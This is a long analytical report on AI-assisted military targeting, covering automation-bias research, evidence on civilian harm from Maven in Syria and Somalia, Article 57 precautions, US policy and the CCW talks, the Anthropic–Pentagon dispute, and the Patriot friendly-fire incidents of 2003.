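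The prescribing experiment also shows why switching the software off is a poor remedy. Participants followed alerts that were wrong, and they missed errors when the software gave no alert, a kind of omission that the West Point experiment could not test. But correct alerts sharply reduced the number of prescribing errors. An army that removed a warning about nearby schools to stop officers from depending on it might hit more schools.

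Training is promising but unproven. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign which cadets received AI training, so they cannot say what caused the difference. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that armed forces should train soldiers' practical judgement instead of relying only on more transparent software. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it is a good reason to limit how many cases one officer handles in a shift.

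Warning people about system errors or making them responsible for the decision has had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of software for choosing job applicants, tested both. In its first task, people who were warned clicked more often on average than a control group but spent less total time looking at the material. People who were made responsible differed in the same ways, but by less. A military force that measured only clicks could mistake this for more careful checking.

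*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explaining the software's reasoning can reduce overreliance. However, Romeo and Conti find that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their accuracy. In the Israeli experiment, similarly, more information closed the gap in approval, but this did not show that the approvals were right. Explanations probably help most when they make a mistake easier to find. For example, "The newest image is seven years old" gives the officer something to check, while "High confidence: matches three sources" mainly reassures the officer.

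Interfaces can also make acceptance too easy. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when users can accept a suggestion without giving a reason or checking it independently. An armed force can change the last condition by removing the default "accept" button and making the officer record which evidence supports the target. Asking officers how sure they feel would be less useful. In one experiment, AI advice made eye doctors more confident even when it had changed their answer from right to wrong.

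Another option is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This would at least show how often the software changes their minds. But participants in both the West Point experiment and the drone simulation answered before they received advice, and in the simulation most still gave in when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first seems to do little to stop people deferring to a machine if they have no evidence to support their answer.

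A stronger check on the warehouse would give a second analyst the original images and recent reports, but not the software's label or the first analyst's conclusion. If the second analyst also concluded that the building held rockets, their agreement would be some evidence that the label was right. None of these military experiments tested such a check, and it would take up some of the time the software saves. A force could limit the check to targets in towns or targets with old images, but it would have to select them by a fixed rule. If it relied on the software to pick out doubtful cases, the second analyst would not see the errors the software had failed to flag.

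## Does AI-assisted targeting reduce harm to civilians?

No public evidence shows that AI-assisted targeting has reduced harm to civilians overall. It plausibly could, because people make many mistakes that software might catch. But a force that makes fewer mistakes per strike can still kill more civilians if it strikes many more targets.

### Why AI might protect civilians

The most detailed case for using AI to protect civilians is *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US defence research organisation. They argued that the debate had mostly been about stopping AI from attacking indiscriminately, and had neglected how AI could protect people.

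Some of the evidence on this question is about human error. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes a study of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years that identified 12 ways military operations harm civilians. Some involve misidentification, when a force mistakes civilians for fighters, and others involve collateral damage, when it harms bystanders while attacking its intended target. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

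Software could help protect civilians by checking the drone footage that analysts have no time to watch. It might find, for example, video of a relief agency unloading food every night at a warehouse being considered as a target.

AI could also give commanders a fuller picture of the civilians around them. The Intercept (2026) describes a Pentagon report on a tool that does this, developed with the help of the Maven Smart System. A defence official called it a "better layer of protection". The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff of the centre that developed the tool.

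Software doesn't get tired, either, and its cues seemed to help tired people in the experiment on undersea threats.

Some of Maven's developers make stronger claims. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if the project had not been delayed in putting AI on drone cameras, Kraus reports. Maven played no part in the strike. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) reports that the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. But *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the strike to confirmation bias, because the operators read ambiguous information as proof that they had found a legitimate target. Better detection would help with missing information but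 would do much less to correct operators who had already decided what they were looking at.

CNA (2024) groups the causes of civilian harm into four kinds of failure:

- breakdowns in communication and command
- poor understanding of the civilian environment
- cognitive bias and false assumptions
- failure to explore ways of reducing the harm

AI seems best suited to the second, and it might help with the fourth by suggesting a smaller bomb or a different time to strike. It could make the third worse if officers trust its output too much.

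Lewis and Ilachinski examine incidents to show which mistakes AI might prevent. Their work is an exception to a complaint that a Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven made to Katrina Manson, that people say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". However, there is no comparable study of mistakes AI has already prevented.

### The Barisha strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound near the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

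The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

The US military said that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined that claim using a confidential military report that NPR had sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection and turn towards the compound. They watched it drive about 165 metres but did not try to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. Even at 24 kilometres an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react.

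A pilot reported secondary explosions, which suggested the van held weapons, but investigators later could not establish what had exploded. CENTCOM judged the claim of civilian deaths "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results.

NPR's account of the military report does not mention AI, so the claim that Maven played a part in the strike rests on Manson's reporting. If that reporting is right, the software correctly detected a van on the road, but a vehicle detector cannot identify the people inside. Humans made that judgement, and Lewis, the CNA researcher who argues that AI can protect civilians, told NPR he would call it a misidentification.

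No one can know what would have happened without Maven. The van might have passed unnoticed, or the troops might have spotted it later, at closer range and with even less time to decide. An early alert could also have helped them block the road or fire warning shots sooner.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is a single case, but Airwars and The Intercept looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. The analysis, published in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from the two rows above it.

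| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

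Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures also cannot show that Maven increased the harm. Shabibi names other causes and considers it "nigh impossible" to isolate the role of AI while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The most important of those other causes is a rule change. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces before then could usually target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they threatened the United States, but afterwards could strike anyone they judged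 to be a member. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said the burden of proof "changed dramatically". US airstrikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, whatever software the force used. Nobody knows how many civilians would have died under those rules in the two later years without Maven. If the number were 100, the actual minimum of 79 would mean that Maven had saved 21 lives. If it were only 60, Maven might have caused 19 additional deaths.

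The dates do not cleanly separate Maven's arrival from the loosening of the rules. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after Maven arrived would remove much of the effect of the rule change, but it would leave even fewer strikes to compare. The "after" period also includes time when Maven was barely in use, because the operators in Somalia found it useless at first and disconnected it.

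The numbers are also small. About nine of the earlier strikes and 31 or more of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians. If the risk per strike had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.

It is also hard to tell who carried out these strikes. A United Nations analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 classed only 14 as US-supported, according to the regional news site Horn Diplomat. Airwars' data suggested that US strikes rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. According to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, most of that increase probably came from crediting other forces' strikes to the United States. Similar errors in the earlier data could have skewed the comparison in either direction.

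Finally, Maven's models were poor in those years. By Manson's account, the first generation detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. The models used in Somalia had at least been trained on footage from that country. Even a perfect comparison of these four years would be weak evidence about the software that US forces use now.

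### Error rates and total errors

Claims that AI makes strikes more precise are usually about the error rate, the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. Harm to civilians depends on the total number of errors, which is the error rate multiplied by the number of strikes.

More accurate targeting software can lead to more wrong strikes if it also makes more recommendations. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the 50 errors, and the other 20 result in wrong strikes. Better software then halves the error rate but makes ten times as many recommendations. Of 10,000 recommendations, 250 are wrong, and reviewers who still catch 60 per cent let 100 through, five times as many as before. If reviewers catch the same share of errors, the number of wrong strikes rises whenever the number of recommendations grows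 by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

To keep the total at 20, the better software would need an error rate of 0.5 per cent, or the reviewers would have to catch 92 per cent of its mistakes. They would probably catch fewer, since they would have ten times as many cases to review.

Supporters could reply that the larger campaign also achieves more. If reviewers approve every correct recommendation, the force hits 9,750 valid targets instead of 950, and the number of wrong strikes for every 100 valid ones falls from about 2.1 to 1.0. If that ends the war sooner or makes a bloody ground assault unnecessary, fewer civilians might die overall. And if the better software made only 1,000 recommendations, there would be ten wrong strikes instead of 20.

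The same improvement in accuracy could result in 10 fewer wrong strikes or 80 more, depending on how many targets the force decides to attack. In Gaza, commanders used the extra capacity to pursue junior militants they had previously left alone.

Strikes on valid targets also kill civilians. If every ten such strikes kill one bystander, 950 strikes kill 95 people and 9,750 kill 975. Better target identification would not prevent these deaths, though a better choice of weapon or timing might.

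Crootof accepts that AI can multiply both targets and mistakes, but argues that careful design of the whole decision process can limit the damage. She cites a finding that as the rate of civilian harm in US special operations missions fell, the rate of successful missions rose, which suggests that limiting harm need not make a force less effective.

### What a fair test would need

Testing whether AI reduces civilian harm would first require records of which strikes used it, and at what step. These are not public, and the military may not have them in usable form. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped to identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility for a civilian death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed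 killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

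The test would also need a comparable set of strikes without AI, in the same war and under the same rules. Maven's early spread might have provided one. Kraus reports that it reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. If the sites received it in different months, researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. But neither the dates nor the strike records for each site are public. For new software, a force could get a better comparison by switching it on for a random half of its shifts. If officers chose when to use it, they might use it mostly for urgent or difficult targets, which would make AI-assisted strikes look worse even if the software helped.

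Independent casualty counts are the most public part of the evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military had confirmed five deaths. Airwars includes an incident if US forces have confirmed it, or if two or more credible sources report it and US forces were probably active nearby. The Pentagon also reports to Congress on civilian harm. In the latest report, which became available online in August 2026, it accepts that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

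*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) still publishes a count of its strikes in Somalia, which had reached 104 for 2026 by the end of November, but stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Military effect is the hardest thing to measure, but if it is left out, a force could appear to protect civilians simply by striking less. AFRICOM once said that 110 airstrikes had killed 800 terrorists and no civilians. Bolduc told The Intercept that men of military age counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected al-Shabaab members in areas considered supportive of the group. AFRICOM disputed this. If Bolduc is right, some dead civilians would have been recorded as fighters, making the strikes look both safer and more effective than they were.

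The number of attacks by al-Shabaab would be a better measure, because it does not depend on how AFRICOM classifies the dead. General Stephen Townsend, who later led the command, said strikes had helped cut car bombings in Mogadishu by a third in 2018. But the Somali army, rival clans and al-Shabaab's own plans also affect the number of attacks, so it would be useful only when compared with the number in an area where US forces fought without the software.

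## What do law and policy require of the person who approves a strike?

An officer who approves a strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, whether a colleague or a program proposed it. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and it applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. No treaty deals specifically with target-recommendation systems.

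The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. The US military's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### What is feasible?

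When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as whatever is practicable given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer facing a launcher that is about to fire can check much less than one planning to bomb a warehouse next week. Britain added that commanders have to rely on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", so an attack on the warehouse does not become unlawful merely because someone later learns that families had moved in.

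Databases make it harder to say what information was available. The officer who approved the Minab strike probably never saw the note that an analyst reportedly made about the school in 2019. A lenient reading of "available" would exclude the note, but a stricter one would include it because the US military already had it and could have shown it to the officer with modest effort.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal came closer to the stricter reading. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

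Better software could therefore make the duty more demanding. If an analyst needed two days to compare the warehouse with every public map, a commander in a hurry could argue that the check was not feasible. That argument fails if software could have done the check in ten seconds and nobody ran it.

### When speed is a choice

Armed forces often lack time because they have decided to attack many targets at once. Suppose a force wants to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, but its staff can properly verify only 400. It may need to hit 300 air-defence sites and missile launchers that day to stop them from shooting down its aircraft or firing at cities. The staff could verify those and another 100. The remaining 600 could wait, since putting a target such as a warehouse on the same list does not make it urgent.

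The commander could reply that surprise has military value and that the enemy may move the rockets out of the warehouse by the second day. Britain's definition allows for such considerations. They might justify acting on weaker evidence against a few important targets, but it would be hard to justify doing so for all 600. Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks, so the people who chose the total of 1,000 share the duty to verify. They cannot easily excuse poor checks by citing a time shortage they created.

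International law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo have written about how this pressure for speed harms civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite Dorsey and Bo's 2025 analysis among several works warning that poorly introduced decision-support systems could turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of the software's output. An officer in that position might approve a strike without verifying anything.

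### When nobody can inspect the reasons

Officers often cannot see how a program reached its recommendation. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are too complicated for a particular user from systems that nobody can fully understand, including the developers. Most large machine-learning systems are opaque in both ways. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

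Article 57 does not require an officer to understand the calculations inside a neural network. Commanders have always relied on informants whose minds they could not inspect. But the officer does need some way to check the conclusion, and the way to do so depends on the target. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human who watches the video can catch the mistake and stop there, because the video shows whether the person is armed.

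Reviewing the underlying evidence would not work for a score based on hundreds of small patterns in a man's phone records, as Lavender's scores reportedly were, because there may be no single piece of evidence that an officer would find convincing. The officer would need independent evidence about the man, or at least reliable tests of how often the software is wrong about people like him.

A legal problem remains even when the error rate is reliable. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. Neither rule sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. If one in ten of the men a program lists is a civilian and the officer cannot tell which, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough doubt to protect all ten. An officer who looks for more evidence about each man is in a much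 stronger legal position.

Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to dangerous results. The first unit to find that a model fails in snow may therefore have an excuse that later units lack once they have read its report.

### Is the existing law enough?

The ICRC insists that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). The phrase "technology or method" is broad enough to include software that does not itself fire weapons.

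Other lawyers think the current rules are adequate if commanders act reasonably. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who had both served as US military lawyers, argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that even autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that existing law can govern their use. If so, the law should apply even more easily to software that leaves the decision to a person. A court would ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information and time would have attacked. It could treat a recommendation much like a radar operator's report, which a commander may trust as far as experience justifies.

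This test's flexibility is an advantage. A rule requiring two analysts and 30 minutes for every target would be too slow against an incoming missile and might be too lax for a hospital.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether an officer acted reasonably, because they would need records of the review, which armed forces seldom publish. A force could fix much of this problem without a new treaty by giving independent investigators access to those records. Chatham House considers a binding international framework unlikely in the short term, but argues that armed forces have their own interest in writing rules against over-reliance on AI.

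### Who is responsible when many people made small mistakes?

Under the protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming a database. The United States called the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident, but still paid China $28 million for the damage.

Holding individuals responsible is much harder. Suppose a clerk never updates the warehouse's entry after the rockets leave, and a developer decides not to add a warning about old records. A planner assumes that the software has checked the entry, and a commander approves the strike after seeing a label, a score and valid coordinates. All four may have been careless, but none meant to bomb displaced families. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, though some courts have also accepted recklessness.

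Past cases without AI ended in much the same way. The committee that reviewed the Belgrade bombing thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be charged, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, so it evidently did not think an outdated entry ruled this out.

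Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems no one can fairly be blamed for a harm. The problem predates AI, but AI adds to the people involved in a strike, such as the developers who train the model and the officers who set its threshold. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. This doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

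If an armed force's procedures require operators to follow recommendations without thinking, much of the blame should shift to whoever wrote the procedures. The force could make those people easier to identify by recording who set each threshold and who decided which checks to skip. If the officer approving the warehouse had followed an order to accept every score above 80, investigators could look up who set that threshold and question them.

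Developers have few duties of their own under the law of war. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only recommends targets. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, said that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate lawfully.

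### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before use.

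The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets that a person has selected. The weapon may point out possible targets to the operator and rank them, as long as the person keeps control of the selection. A recommendation program built into a launcher's controls would therefore come under the directive, but would normally not need the senior review.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover the Maven Smart System, which is planning software that runs at headquarters and passes targets to many different weapons. Even if it did, Maven could comply by letting officers reject its recommendations. The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what evidence the officer must see.

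Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026. Because it is a policy and not a statute, a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon by law from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It would do little about an officer who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds, since that officer has authorised the strike. The Senate committee's bill to limit Pete Hegseth's travel funds would not change the approval rules either. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

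### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that work without human intervention. Software that waits for an officer's approval therefore does not meet the definition.

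In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons under the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block the negotiations.

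The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and most participants initially backed it. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text weakened overnight. The "protocol" became "an instrument", though a draft at about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" one with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

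A group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous technologies. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

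The experts' May 2025 draft is about autonomous weapons, but one of its provisions would also suit recommendation systems very well. Kahn and colleagues quote the instruction to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

Other initiatives cover military AI more broadly. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution encouraging discussions of military AI among governments, companies and researchers. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, from 2023, had support from nearly 60 countries by October 2024. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, held its third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed the meeting's declaration, and the United States and China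 did not.

| | Covers recommendation systems? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Yes, like any other way of choosing targets | Yes, for states that ratified it |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | No, under the UN definition | Undecided |
| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | No | No |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Yes | No |
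| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Yes | No |

An officer who ignored Article 57 could break the law even if the software had been fully approved. Ignoring the Political Declaration would not violate any treaty.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute raised the separate question of whether a company may limit how an armed force uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms of service restricted the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had accepted these restrictions but demanded during a renegotiation that Anthropic remove them and allow "any lawful use".

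Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". The designation requires suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military force. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, even if the company that made it disapproves. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on a single AI supplier for its classified systems and could not simply switch on another. This dependence made any restriction by that supplier more serious.

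Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can do. On this view, a developer that knows how its model fails should be able to refuse to supply it for certain uses, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

Part of the disagreement is about how much "lawful" rules out. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful use" could include weapons that Anthropic's terms would exclude. The Pentagon can fairly argue that a public authority should decide whether to allow such weapons, though critics can reply that the Pentagon wrote the directive and can loosen it. Companies can also change their terms, and voters have no say in them. A targeting staff that used models from four suppliers might also have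 to follow four different lists of forbidden uses.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits covers target recommendation. Maven reportedly used Claude in the Iran war during the dispute over them, and US officers approved the strikes. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits in full, the officer reviewing the Minab file would still have had the same software and the same duty to verify the target.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with different results. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

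On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Meanwhile, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

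## Where do machines already attack without a person approving each strike?

Machines attack without a person approving each shot mainly in missile defence, where they have been able to do so for decades. In Ukraine, many drones now steer themselves through the last part of an attack, but a person usually chooses the target first. Russia has begun using drones that appear to choose their own targets, and Ukrainian investigators say one of them killed three civilians in July 2026.

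### Missiles and shells

Air defence used a kind of target-recommendation system long before modern AI. From the late 1950s, a US computer network called SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences could intercept them. The operators then gave the order to attack, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) names three US systems that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence. Aegis links a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and the US Department of War says it cuts the time between detecting and engaging a threat to seconds. Patriot is a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons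 that could work this way under human supervision.

Armed forces accepted weapons that fire without a person approving each shot because people are too slow to stop a missile that is seconds away. Mortar shells fired at a base leave almost as little time, and the US Army uses a land version of the Phalanx naval gun against them.

The targets also make automation easier to accept. A missile has nobody on board, and few civilian objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves. The gun covers only a small area around the ship and fires only at approaching objects. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can turn it off.

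Misidentification can still happen when a weapon is used for defense. The crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner in 1988.

A few autonomous weapons are made for attack. ARI's list also includes drones like the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Radars, too, are fairly easy to identify by their transmissions, but the signal does not show who is nearby.

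### How the Patriot shot down allied aircraft

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, thought the mode unsuitable for it because the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify.

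When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use its automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to handle each step.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) lists eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

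The Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the crew was working in isolation. The newly trained operators fired in "perceived self-defence", according to a US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal.

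Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile found the F-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

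In this second case, nobody decided to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule was supposed to return control to a person, but it only worked if that person understood what the machine would do next.

The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements, a rate that a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report calls unacceptable. This was partly due to the same base-rate problem that affects lists of suspected fighters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, two million observations would still produce two false alarms, compared with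 nine real missiles.

The Board also found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that supervision can be made reliable, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules put a human on the loop.

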